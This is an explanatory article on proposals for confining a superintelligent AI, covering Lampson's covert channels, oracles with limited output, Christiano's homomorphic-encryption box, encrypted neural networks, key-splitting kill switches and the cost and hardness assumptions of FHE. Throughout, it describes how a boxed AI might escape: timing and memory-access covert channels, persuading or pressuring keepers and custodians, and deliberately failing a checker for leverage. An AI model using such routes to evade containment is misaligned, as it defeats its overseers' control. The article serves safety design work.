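# Cryptographic and low-bandwidth proposals for confining a superintelligent AI

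## The confinement problem and the parts of a box

AI confinement, also called boxing or containment, means running an AI inside a box, which is any arrangement meant to stop it from affecting the world except through outputs its keepers allow. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list all three terms as keywords. Software engineers build weak boxes every day, usually called sandboxes, for programs they have not yet vetted. A small number of researchers have tried to design boxes for the much harder case of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, which may also be hostile. Their ideas come from cryptography, computer security and philosophy.

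### Why run an AI that nobody trusts

One reason to run a dangerous machine, rather than leave it switched off, is to test it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, and a careful team that built one would want to test it before relying on it. The same three researchers' *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) points out that if the system is at or above human level, the test may itself be unsafe, because many goals give a system reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Even a system built only to prove theorems would have a reason to escape the box, because it could prove more of them with the computers outside.

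Another reason is that the AI might produce something valuable that people can check. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagines asking an untrusted AI to design a trustworthy one, and running the untrusted AI under encryption so that nothing gets out until the design passes an automatic test. Stuart Armstrong gives a more political reason in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a "safe" autonomous AI to carry their own values, but they could all agree that a safe question-answering AI stays in its box and answers accurately, which is a much shorter specification.

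Training may also fail to make an AI trustworthy in the first place. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) argues that a model can behave well during training and differently afterwards, so developers also need to confine the running system. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports the company's view that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this needs more technical work. A year later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If caution puts companies at a real commercial disadvantage, somebody may well end up with a system that nobody has shown to be safe.

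### Assuming the worst

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be hostile, or how good it would be at manipulating people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore assume the worst case, in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and values escape above everything else.

In their model, a person asks a question and the AI picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads to the AI's release. Release brings the maximum reward and every other outcome brings strictly less, so an AI that maximises reward picks *e*. The model does not specify how *e* works, so it could be a persuasive sentence, a bribe, or a blueprint with a hidden purpose. A designer who accepts the model can either remove *e* from the list or ensure that it no longer brings the highest reward.

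Designers assume the worst case because a box that holds the most dangerous AI should also hold milder ones. Computer-security researchers routinely work this way, and Mickens and colleagues plan for an AI that studies its own sandbox to find a way out and manipulates the technicians who service the hardware. Informal role-playing games, in which a person playing the AI sometimes persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it, have made the assumption look less far-fetched. The assumption does not include an estimate of how likely such an AI is. A design called "broken" because it fails against an arbitrarily intelligent AI might still hold one that is only somewhat cleverer than its keepers.

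### Lampson's untrusted program

The confinement problem is older than any of these proposals. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the program that called it. He described a customer with confidential data who needs a service, which is a program owned by someone else who would like to see the data. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence, but if it leaks the data, there will generally be no sign of it.

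Some leaks are crude, such as when the service keeps a copy of the data in its own memory or writes it to a file that its owner can open. Others are harder to spot. The owner must receive a bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The service can also open and close a file in a prearranged pattern while the owner's program keeps testing whether the file is in use. Or it can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. This last signal is faint and noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code would still get a message through as long as the effect was not exactly zero.

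He sorted the routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs that everyone expects. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

His first requirement was that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he thought this quite impractical, since even reading a disk involves the operating system. His more workable rule, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the service down or adds pointless disk reads until the load matches a pattern fixed in advance. Where this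 is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a known upper limit on the leak. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of speed.

Most of this carries over to an AI, with slightly different names. The permitted channel, through which the AI may send answers out, corresponds to Lampson's bill. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information out. Examples include heat, radio emissions, power consumption and the moment at which an answer appears. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as sending information by when something happens rather than by what happens. A side channel becomes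 a covert channel when a program uses it on purpose to send a message.

Lampson's problem differs from AI boxing in two ways. Lampson's rules let the program tell its caller anything, because the caller is the customer and already owns the data. In an AI box, the caller is the person who asked the question, and the answer may be the dangerous part. Lampson's service also has an owner outside who knows the code and is waiting for the signal. A boxed AI may have no such partner, so it is less clear what it would gain from heating a room. Christiano wrote that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with heat or radiation. Rather than try to settle this, he looked for a box that would make the question irrelevant.

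### The leakproof dilemma

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers uses the word "singularity" to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In 2010 he suggested that the early generations should exist only in a simulated world inside a computer, where the simulated laws would prevent their actions from affecting the outside world. People could watch these systems in many environments and release them only after judging them benign. He called the ideal version of this plan a "leakproof" singularity.

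He then argued that the ideal is self-defeating. If nothing leaks out, nobody can observe or use the systems, and there was no point in building them. If people do observe them, information has crossed the boundary and affected the people who control the exit. A superintelligence that could talk to them might offer cures for diseases or an end to poverty. Even one that never addressed anybody could, if it knew enough human psychology, behave in whatever way would lead its observers to let it out.

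So Chalmers added a second requirement that as little information as possible should leak *in*. That rules out conversation and human texts, and ideally any quirk of the simulated world that hints at its designers. He doubted that even this would contain a system far above human level, but thought an imperfect version was worth having for earlier and weaker systems.

The first half of the dilemma is hard to dispute. The second half holds in full only if any information that makes a box useful is also enough for an escape, and most later proposals are attempts to find an amount of information that is useful but too small for an escape. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, recast the puzzle as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a security protocol for it. In reply, Chalmers welcomed the connection to Lampson but was unsure about Yampolskiy's view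 that the AI should never come out. He reasoned that somebody will probably build an unconfined superhuman AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

### Oracles and bits

The usual way to look for that gap is to build an oracle, an AI whose only allowed action is answering questions. The box has to enforce that restriction. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who examined the idea with Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

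The information in an answer can be measured exactly, in bits. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two possibilities. If an oracle must pick one of 32 options, five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its pick, because each question can halve the remaining options, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The answer therefore carries 5 bits. In general, a choice among *k* possibilities carries at most log2 *k* bits, and less if the reader could partly predict the answer.

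The information an AI can send over several answers is the sum of the bits each answer can carry. Two answers, each chosen from a list of 32, allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, so a limit on each answer limits the total only if the number of questions is also limited. Side channels add to the total. If the AI can choose in which of four seconds to deliver its answer, anyone with a clock may receive two bits beyond those in the answer itself.

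Lampson's limit on how much information leaks can also hold without limiting the damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, revisits Lampson's customer but supposes that the service and its owner can both reason strategically. If both can work out which single fact about the customer would do the most damage, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan, the service can use its one leaked bit to reveal that fact.

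### The parts of a box

Six parts recur in the designs. The first is the place where the AI runs, which can be an ordinary computer, a simulated world, special hardware, or a computer that handles the AI only in encrypted form. In the hardware design by Mickens and colleagues, the AI and its supervising software run on separate processor cores, and the AI's cores have no physical connection to the supervisor's memory. The second part is the checker, a simple and trusted program that tests the AI's output before any of it is released. Christiano calls it the arbiter. The third part is the limit on how much information may leave. Armstrong's paper considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", or about 1.6 bits per answer.

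The fourth part is what the AI remembers. A reset erases everything the AI has learned or stored since its keepers started it, so that a fresh copy answers each question, much as Lampson wanted from his service. Some designers also try to make the AI care only about a single episode, usually one question and its reward.

The fifth part is walls and procedures. Armstrong suggests putting the AI in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker. He prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, cannot break down a wall. Mickens and colleagues add machinery that physically disconnects network cables or floods the data centre, and they require administrators to vote on important decisions. The last part is the people who read the AI's answers, whom designers cannot redesign.

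Builders can combine these parts, and Armstrong wants them to. But each family of proposals bases its main security argument on a few parts and takes others as given.

| Family of proposals | Parts that carry the argument | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted box (Christiano), with later variants that split the program among several computers | Where the program runs; the checker | An automatic test that can recognise a safe answer |
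| Low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short fixed list or sends very few bits (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | How much may leave; an AI that cares only about the current episode | Walls that already hold; a list with no dangerous entry |
| Counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Who reads the answers, and when | Walls that already hold; an automatic scoring system that the AI cannot manipulate |
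| Resets between questions (Armstrong) | What the AI remembers | Other limits on what a single answer can do |
| Leakproof protocols and isolation hardware (Yampolskiy; Mickens and colleagues) | Walls and procedures; where the program runs | In the hardware design, a separate detector that recognises misbehaviour |

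## Running an AI under homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run any program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result, without being able to read either. With ordinary encryption, a hospital can keep encrypted records on a rented computer, but it has to decrypt them there before searching them, and then whoever controls the computer can read them. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that FHE might be possible but could not find a secure way to do it. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found one in 2009.

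People normally use FHE to protect their data from a computer they do not trust. In an encrypted AI box, the AI is the data, and the encryption instead protects the computer and everything around it from the AI.

### A toy scheme

Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains the method with a scheme that needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, the owner of the key picks two random numbers, a large *q* and a small *r*, and computes

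*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

To decrypt, the owner divides *c* by *p* and looks at the remainder, which is 2*r* + *m*. Since 2*r* is even, the remainder is odd when *m* is 1 and even when *m* is 0.

With a key of 1001, the bit 1 encrypts to 7007 + 4 + 1 = 7012 when *q* = 7 and *r* = 2, and to 5005 + 6 + 1 = 5012 when *q* = 5 and *r* = 3. Someone who does not know the key can still add and multiply these two numbers.

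| Encrypted number | Remainder on division by 1001 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7012 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5012 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7012 + 5012 = 12,024 | 12 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 7012 × 5012 = 35,144,144 | 35 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 35,144,144 × 35,144,144 | 224 | 0 (wrong) | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and AND gives 1 if both are. Adding the encrypted numbers performs XOR on the hidden bits, and multiplying them performs AND. Adding 1 to an encrypted number flips its bit. Any calculation with a fixed number of steps can be broken down into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of these operations. A computer that could add and multiply encrypted bits indefinitely could therefore run any program.

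The small random remainder protects the key. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of the key, such as 7007 and 5005, and Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor would produce the key, 1001, in three steps. Applied to 7012 and 5012, the same method gives 4 instead. Trial and error would still find a key as short as 1001, but real keys run to thousands of digits, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover such a number from its near-multiples. Gentry and his colleagues proved that anyone who could break the whole-number scheme could also solve that problem. The scheme's security therefore depends on the hardness assumption that the problem has no efficient solution.

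So far only the owner can encrypt. To let other people do it, the owner publishes a public key, which is a list of encryptions of 0, such as 3005 and 4008. Anyone can then encrypt the bit 1 by adding some of these numbers to it. For example, 3005 + 4008 + 1 = 7014, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 1001.

### Noise and bootstrapping

The last row of the table went wrong because of the remainder, which cryptographers call noise. Addition adds the noise of the two numbers and multiplication multiplies it, so 5 and 7 became 12 and then 35. Multiplying the product by itself takes the noise to 35 × 35 = 1225, which is larger than the key. Division by 1001 then leaves 224, an even number, and the owner reads a 0 where there should be a 1. (Gentry's version allows negative noise as well, so the limit there is half the key.)

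A longer key allows more multiplications before decryption fails. With the sizes Gentry suggests, where the noise has *n* bits and the key has *n*² bits, the product of roughly *n* freshly encrypted numbers still decrypts correctly. An AI would need much longer chains of multiplications.

Gentry's remedy is bootstrapping. Decryption removes noise because it recovers the plain bit, but the computer must not have the key. However, decryption is itself a calculation, so the computer can do it under a second layer of encryption. The owner writes the first key in binary (1001 is 1111101001) and encrypts each of those bits under a second key. The computer encrypts the bits of its noisy number under the same second key, then runs the decryption procedure on all the encrypted bits. The result is the original bit, encrypted under the second key. The old noise is gone, and the new noise comes only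 from the decryption steps, so it is about the same however long the earlier calculation was. The computer can then do another operation and refresh the result again.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a second box, which already contains the key to the first, and carries on with the second box's gloves.

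The trick works only if decryption, plus one further operation, stays within the noise limit. The toy key is much too short for this. Even the full-sized version slightly exceeds the limit, because dividing by a long key takes too many multiplications. Gentry solved this by publishing a hint about the key, a long list of numbers containing a small secret subset that adds up to 1/*p*. Decryption then consists mostly of adding a few numbers. This change adds a second hardness assumption, that nobody can efficiently find the secret subset.

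Bootstrapping also requires the computer to hold an encrypted copy of the secret key while it works. The owner can prepare a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the length of the chain then limits the length of the calculation. Encrypting one key under itself removes the limit. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploits this, but it is usually hard to prove that encrypting a key under itself is safe.

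### Christiano's protocol

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* applies fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to a hypothetical self-improving AI that Christiano calls Hal. Its keepers want Hal to write a trustworthy AI, and Christiano assumes they have a checker that can recognise one. The protocol has six steps.

1. On a separate machine, the keepers generate a public key and a secret key. They encrypt Hal's source code with the public key, along with any information about the world that they want Hal to have.
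2. The host, which is the computer that will run Hal, receives the encrypted material and the public key. It runs Hal for a set time. Anything Hal writes to its output is also encrypted.
3. The keepers destroy Hal and keep only the encrypted output.
4. The host runs the checker on that output, still under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit, meaning "pass" or "fail".
5. The keepers decrypt this bit and nothing else.
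6. After a "fail" they stop. After a "pass", the host runs the new AI under encryption, and the keepers decrypt only what the new AI outputs.

Several readers of the post thought that step 2 was impossible, because FHE hides data and Hal is a program. One cited a proof by Barak and colleagues that no general method can scramble every program so that people can run it without learning anything else about it. Christiano replied that the host would run an interpreter, a public program that reads instructions in some programming language and carries them out. Hal's code is the interpreter's input, so FHE can hide it like any other data. Barak's result concerns scrambled programs whose output anybody can read, so it does not apply to FHE, which keeps the output encrypted.

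Hal can still choose to fail the test. One commenter suggested that it might do so in the hope that its keepers would try again with a similar AI and more computing power. If the keepers need a "pass", even control over this one-bit result gives Hal some influence.

### The security proof

The argument that Hal cannot get out is what cryptographers call a reduction. It shows that any failure of the box would also be a failure of the encryption, and it uses a property called semantic security. In the test that defines this property, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length. Somebody tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker has to say which message it is. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. The encryption has to involve randomness, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt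 both messages with the public key and see which result matches.

Suppose that Hal, running under encryption, could sometimes set fire to the host. An attacker could then choose two messages of the same length, Hal's code and a harmless program that adds up zeros. The attacker receives one of them at random in encrypted form and runs it on the host, which requires only the public key. If a fire breaks out, the attacker answers "Hal", and otherwise "harmless". If Hal starts a fire in one run out of ten and the harmless program never does, the attacker is right every time the message is harmless and one time in ten when it is Hal, or 55% of the time. An advantage of five percentage points over guessing would completely break semantic security. So if the scheme is semantically secure, Hal cannot start fires noticeably more often than the harmless program.

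The same argument applies to heat, radio signals and anything else a person or an instrument could detect. It also holds if the host is badly built. A reader suggested that Hal might send Morse code by alternating long and short calculations, or exploit a hardware flaw like Spectre or Meltdown, which let programs read data they should not see. Christiano answered that FHE is designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the computer running the encrypted program, so the computer's flaws do not matter. The host performs the same additions and multiplications whatever the encrypted numbers stand for, and nobody without the key can tell what they stand for.

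Hal's intelligence does not help it either. Because Hal runs on a real computer in a feasible amount of time, any plan it devises is part of an efficient attack, which the hardness assumption already rules out. Christiano wrote that "there is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right." He accepted that he could be wrong about the laws of physics, what quantum computers can do or how long the keys need to be, but a designer makes these mistakes before the AI starts.

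An encrypted box has an advantage over other kinds of box because its designer has to be right about fewer things, most of which people can study in advance. The designer of a bunker has to think of every way out, and a superintelligence may think of one the designer missed.

### Fixed running times and memory patterns

Hal's run and the harmless run must look the same to someone who cannot read the encrypted numbers, so the two programs must have the same length, take the same number of steps and access memory in the same order.

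FHE enforces much of this by itself. Ordinary programs use the values of their data to choose the next step, such as whether to repeat a loop. A processor cannot do this with encrypted data, because it cannot tell whether the condition holds. If it could, according to *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024), an attacker could narrow down a secret number by comparing it with known ones, halving the range each time. An FHE program must therefore compute every branch and combine the results. To choose between *a* and *b* according to an encrypted bit *s*, it calculates *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*, which equals *a* if *s* is 1 and *b* if *s* is 0.

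*A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) describes a tool for converting ordinary programs to run under FHE. Loops in these programs must run a fixed number of times, and arrays must have a fixed size. A function cannot return early, because the computer has to evaluate all of it regardless of the input. Under these rules, Hal cannot pause or finish early. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* (2013) that a program run this way always takes as long as it would in the worst case. The length of the output must also be fixed. In Gentry's example, a search through encrypted files returns exactly one megabyte, and the computer pads the results with zeros or cuts them off to fit.

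Memory causes more trouble, because the host has to process every entry in a table each time the program looks one up. Reading only the needed entry, as an ordinary computer does, would reveal information about the encrypted data. A commenter on Christiano's post calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower for this reason alone. Christiano thought that other styles of programming would slow down far less. The commenter also pointed out that a neural network would be well suited to encryption, because its calculations follow a known pattern of connections and the host has to evaluate every simulated neuron anyway.

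Gentry notes that a customer who reveals which 1% of her data contains the files she wants can cut the work by a factor of 100. In an AI box, this would open a covert channel if the AI's code decided which 1% to use. A choice among 100 blocks of memory carries up to log2 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the AI could make a new choice at each lookup. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs*, Hamlin, Holmgren and colleagues (2019) tried to make FHE efficient for programs that jump around in memory, and they describe hiding the sequence of addresses as a central difficulty. Keepers who want the full guarantee have to accept the slower method of processing all the data or find an efficient way to hide the addresses.

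The length of the program and its total running time are always visible. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, recommends setting both well above what the program needs. Whoever prepares the program pads it with unused space and has it store its answer in a fixed place, so the answer survives if the computer runs longer than necessary. Since the keepers choose both numbers before the AI starts, the AI cannot use them to send a message.

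### Keeping the secret key away from the AI

The proof covers the host, whatever flaws the host has, but not the machine that generates the keys, encrypts Hal's code and decrypts the final bit. If that machine leaks the key, for example through radiation, the guarantee no longer holds. Bootstrapping puts an encrypted copy of the key on the host, which is safe under the assumptions already described, but the unencrypted key must never be there.

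The random numbers used in the encryption must also stay secret. A reader asked whether Hal, if it knew the public key, could search for messages whose encrypted form would mean something to a person watching the host. This is possible with some schemes, and one reply gave the example of RSA, a widely used form of encryption in which it is easy to find a message whose encrypted version begins with 001001. But FHE can encrypt the same bit in an enormous number of ways, so Hal cannot predict what its messages will look like from outside without knowing the random numbers.

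In the toy example, the owner decrypts a single bit by first computing the remainder 35, which holds more information about the calculation than the bit does. The decrypting machine should therefore discard the remainder and release only whether it is odd or even, which here gives a bit of 1.

Another reader pointed out that the people holding the key might see a "fail" and decrypt the rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano hoped to prevent this by destroying the original key and leaving a restricted one that opens only approved outputs. FHE does not provide such a key, though he was confident that cryptographers could develop one. In a much later comment, he wrote that indistinguishability obfuscation would be a more natural tool for the box, though he expected it to be even less competitive than FHE. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs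 with identical behaviour the scrambled version came from.

The keepers also have to know that the host ran the right program. *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* warns that FHE hides the data but does not verify which calculation the computer performed. Hal cannot tamper with the host, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could defeat the protocol without breaking any encryption by replacing the checker with a program that always returns an encrypted "pass".

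### From "undetectable" to "harmless"

The proof shows that no efficient observer can tell Hal's run from a harmless one, but the keepers want to know that the run does no harm. For physical damage, the second follows from the first. People notice fires, blackouts and epidemics, so the proof covers them, and it is hard to think of a physical disaster that no practical test could ever detect.

The step places heavy demands on the encryption. Some harms take years to appear, and an observer who waits for them can use all the computing that anybody does in the meantime, so the keys have to be long enough to withstand that much computation. Hal's encrypted memory still contains all of Hal's thoughts, and FHE only makes it impractical to extract them. If someone broke the scheme ten years later, an old copy would become readable, so the keepers would have to delete the encrypted version as thoroughly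 as the plain one.

Knowing that they are running Hal, and not a program that adds up zeros, may affect the keepers even if the host behaves identically. One commenter imagined that Hal would simulate people and that the keepers, expecting this, would come under moral pressure to let it out. Christiano replied that this danger exists as soon as anybody possesses the code of such an AI, and that the box does not make it worse. Another reader thought that actually running the code would make the threat more vivid. The proof does not settle this disagreement, because its observer does not know which of the two programs is running.

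Harm could also occur entirely within the computation. If simulated people can suffer, Hal could make a great many of them suffer without affecting the outside world. The proof does not cover this, and the encryption would prevent anyone from noticing it.

### Keepers who cannot watch

Fully homomorphic encryption hides the AI from its keepers as thoroughly as from everyone else. Christiano remarked that an outsider could not tell whether the AI had given up and was just sitting there. This rules out Chalmers's plan of watching AIs in a simulated world before deciding whether to release them. It also rules out the detector in the hardware design by Mickens and colleagues, which must detect misbehaviour to react to it.

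Encryption also hides ordinary mistakes. If a bug makes Hal crash in the first second, the host keeps adding and multiplying until the time is up, and the checker returns "fail". It returns the same answer if Hal refuses to cooperate or does its best but is not clever enough. The keepers cannot tell which of these happened, so they cannot easily improve the next attempt.

The keepers could use the secret key to look inside, but then they would be reading material that Hal had shaped, which is what the box was supposed to prevent. A safer option would be to run an automatic monitor under encryption and decrypt only its verdict. But each verdict would let out a little more information, and the keepers would need a program that can recognise misbehaviour by a superintelligence, which may be as hard to write as the checker.

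In the same late comment, Christiano wrote that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the proposal or considered it interesting. FHE also remains slow. *FHE can't save us* says it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. Others have still built on the idea, usually by dropping its most inconvenient parts.

### Trask's encrypted network

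Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), published working code for a small encrypted neural network. A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts after each error. Trask encrypted the weights and trained the network on unencrypted data, so its predictions and the error signals it learned from were also encrypted. Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt individual predictions or the whole network. The encryption also protects the network from theft, because a thief who copied the weights could not read them.

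Most of the work in a neural network is addition and multiplication, which suits FHE. One exception is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Trask replaced it with the first few terms of its Taylor series, a sum of powers that begins 1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48 + *x*⁵/480. At *x* = 1 these four terms agree with the sigmoid to three decimal places. At *x* = 4 they give 2.3, while the sigmoid gives 0.98, so the substitute works only while the numbers inside the network stay small. To avoid decimals, Trask multiplied everything by a factor such as 1,000 and rounded to whole numbers. He demonstrated the method on the XOR function and on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. He chose the encryption scheme for its simplicity and warned that it was possibly less secure than the alternatives.

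*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as one way to box an AGI, since an operator can choose when to decrypt the system's predictions and actions. But in Trask's design, nothing checks the predictions before a person reads them, so the AI can still influence the outside world through that person. In *Building Safe A.I*, a LessWrong discussion of the tutorial, one reader objected that a superintelligence could probably escape by persuading someone to let it out. Christiano's protocol avoids this by having a program examine the output before any person does.

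Trask also wrote that, from the AI's point of view, the entire outside world is encrypted. One reader saw this as the main benefit, because an AI that cannot read its sensors cannot tell whether an action serves its goals. That would apply only to signals that reach the AI in a form it cannot use. The network has to be able to use its training data to learn, so Trask's encryption restricts what it can do to the world but not what it can learn about the world from the data its operators provide.

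### Splitting the key as an off switch

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes using FHE to switch an AI off. The AI would run under encryption permanently and exchange readable messages with the world only through a scrambled program, which would assemble the secret key from at least *m* of *n* pieces. Each piece would have its own custodian. The custodians would monitor what goes in and out, and destroy their pieces if they saw signs of bad behaviour.

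If the key is split into ten pieces and six are needed to use it, any five custodians can shut the AI off for good by destroying their pieces, because only five remain. A thief would need to steal six. A higher threshold makes theft harder and shutdown easier, but also makes it easier to lose the AI by accident. After a shutdown, the AI may keep calculating, but it can no longer read anything from outside or send anything people can read.

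A commenter answered that distributing keys to a physical switch in the server room would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the switch was never the weak point. The proposal's author listed several advantages over a physical switch. Without the key, the AI could not understand the outside world or act on it directly, and a stolen copy would be useless. Custodians could remain anonymous, which would make them hard to threaten, and combining digital keys would probably delay the AI's messages less than combining physical ones. But the custodians have to read the AI's decrypted output to judge it, so the AI can try to persuade them. The author agreed that people were the weakest link and described the scheme as a marginal improvement.

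The scheme also loses most of the benefit of Christiano's proof, because the AI communicates with the world the whole time it is in use. Destroying the key prevents further messages but cannot undo the effects of earlier ones. For example, if the AI has already persuaded someone to run an unencrypted program it designed, that program can keep running without the key.

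## Speed, hardness assumptions and splitting the AI among several computers

Christiano's box has a strong security proof, but it makes the AI far slower, and the proof depends on a mathematical problem that somebody might solve. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is much faster and does not depend on any such problem. It splits the AI among several computers so that no single computer's share reveals anything about it, but the keepers have to rely on the computers not combining their shares.

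### What the encryption costs

*FHE can't save us* gives a rough slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, but the examples behind it vary even more. In one, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. An ordinary processor needs a few nanoseconds, so the encrypted multiplication is more than a billion times slower. The same author's notes include an example with a smaller slowdown, in which a 2019 FHE scheme took 1.8 seconds to recognise one handwritten digit with a small neural network. Without encryption, the author's laptop averaged 0.91 milliseconds per digit over 10,000 digits, about 2,000 times faster.

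One reason for the gap is packing. Some FHE schemes can put thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and add or multiply all of them in a single operation. Neural networks benefit because they apply the same operation to long lists of numbers. A single multiplication leaves nearly all the space in the object unused.

Encryption would probably slow a large language model more than the digit recogniser, which is so small that it may not need bootstrapping, the slow procedure that removes noise. Companies that offer encrypted AI services also tend to encrypt only the customer's question and leave the model's weights readable, which makes the multiplications faster. The keepers of a boxed AI have to encrypt the weights too, because the weights are the AI.

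Suppose a large model normally needs one minute to write a long answer. With a slowdown of 2,000, the encrypted answer takes 33 hours, and with a slowdown of 1,000,000 it takes almost two years. Christiano wanted his AI to design another AI, which is a much longer job. Eight hours of ordinary work would take 22 months at the lower slowdown and about 900 years at the higher one. Extra computers would only partly help, because a language model writes one word at a time.

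The post also gives a formula for the computation required, λ⁴ × 2^*L*, where λ is the security level, typically 128, and *L* is the program's depth, the number of operations that must run one after another. Taken literally, the formula rules out any large program. λ⁴ is about 270 million, and a depth of only 100 multiplies this by about 10^30.

The exponential part of the formula applies to a scheme without bootstrapping. In Gentry's toy scheme, multiplying two equally noisy numbers doubles the number of digits in the noise, so *L* rounds of multiplication need a key about 2^*L* times as long. Bootstrapping stops this growth. Each refresh takes the same time however deep the program is, so the total time rises in proportion to the number of operations. The post mistakenly presents its formula as including bootstrapping. The formula also conflicts with the post's own range for the overhead,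 because an overhead that doubled with every layer of operations would soon pass 1,000,000.

The obstacle is therefore a large but fixed overhead, which special chips could reduce. In the post's optimistic scenario, which assumes several breakthroughs in chips and algorithms, the overhead falls to a factor of between 10 and 100. The one-minute answer would then take between ten minutes and an hour and 40 minutes, which patient keepers could accept. The post's author doubts the chips will arrive in time, since they would take years to reach large-scale production.

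These figures are for running a finished AI. A team that trains the AI without encryption already has an unboxed copy, so the post assumes that training must also be encrypted. At current prices, a 1,000-fold overhead would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $100 billion.

### Learning With Errors

Gentry's toy scheme relies on the difficulty of finding a secret number from its near-multiples. Most later FHE schemes rely on a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE). Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that LWE also underlies most of the encryption that NIST, the US standards institute, has selected to withstand quantum computers.

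LWE asks for the solution to a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Take the secret numbers *x* = 7 and *y* = 40, and calculate modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The attacker sees two equations:

10*x* + 3*y* ≈ 90

4*x* + 25*y* ≈ 17

The exact right-hand sides are 89 and 18, so each equation is off by one. Treating the equations as exact and solving them in the usual way gives *x* = 19 and *y* = 34, which is far from the secret. More equations do not make this method work, because combining equations also combines their errors. With two unknowns, an attacker who has a few more equations can try all 10,201 possible pairs. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns or more, too many for trial and error.

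To encrypt a bit, the owner of the secret makes a new equation and adds 50, about half of 101, to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. With the coefficients 10 and 3 and an error of 1, the bit 1 becomes 89 + 1 + 50 = 140, which is 39 modulo 101. To decrypt it, the owner subtracts 89 and gets −50, which is 51 modulo 101. This is close to 50, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 101 would mean the bit is 0. The errors are the noise in this scheme, and bootstrapping removes them as in Gentry's.

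Cryptographers often picture LWE as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Without the errors, the right-hand sides of the equations would together form a point on such a grid, and the published numbers form a point slightly off it. To find the secret, the attacker looks for the nearest grid point. Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* describes the closely related problem of finding the shortest repeating step in a large, random-looking lattice. People can solve that problem by eye in two dimensions, but for generic lattices the time the best known methods take grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

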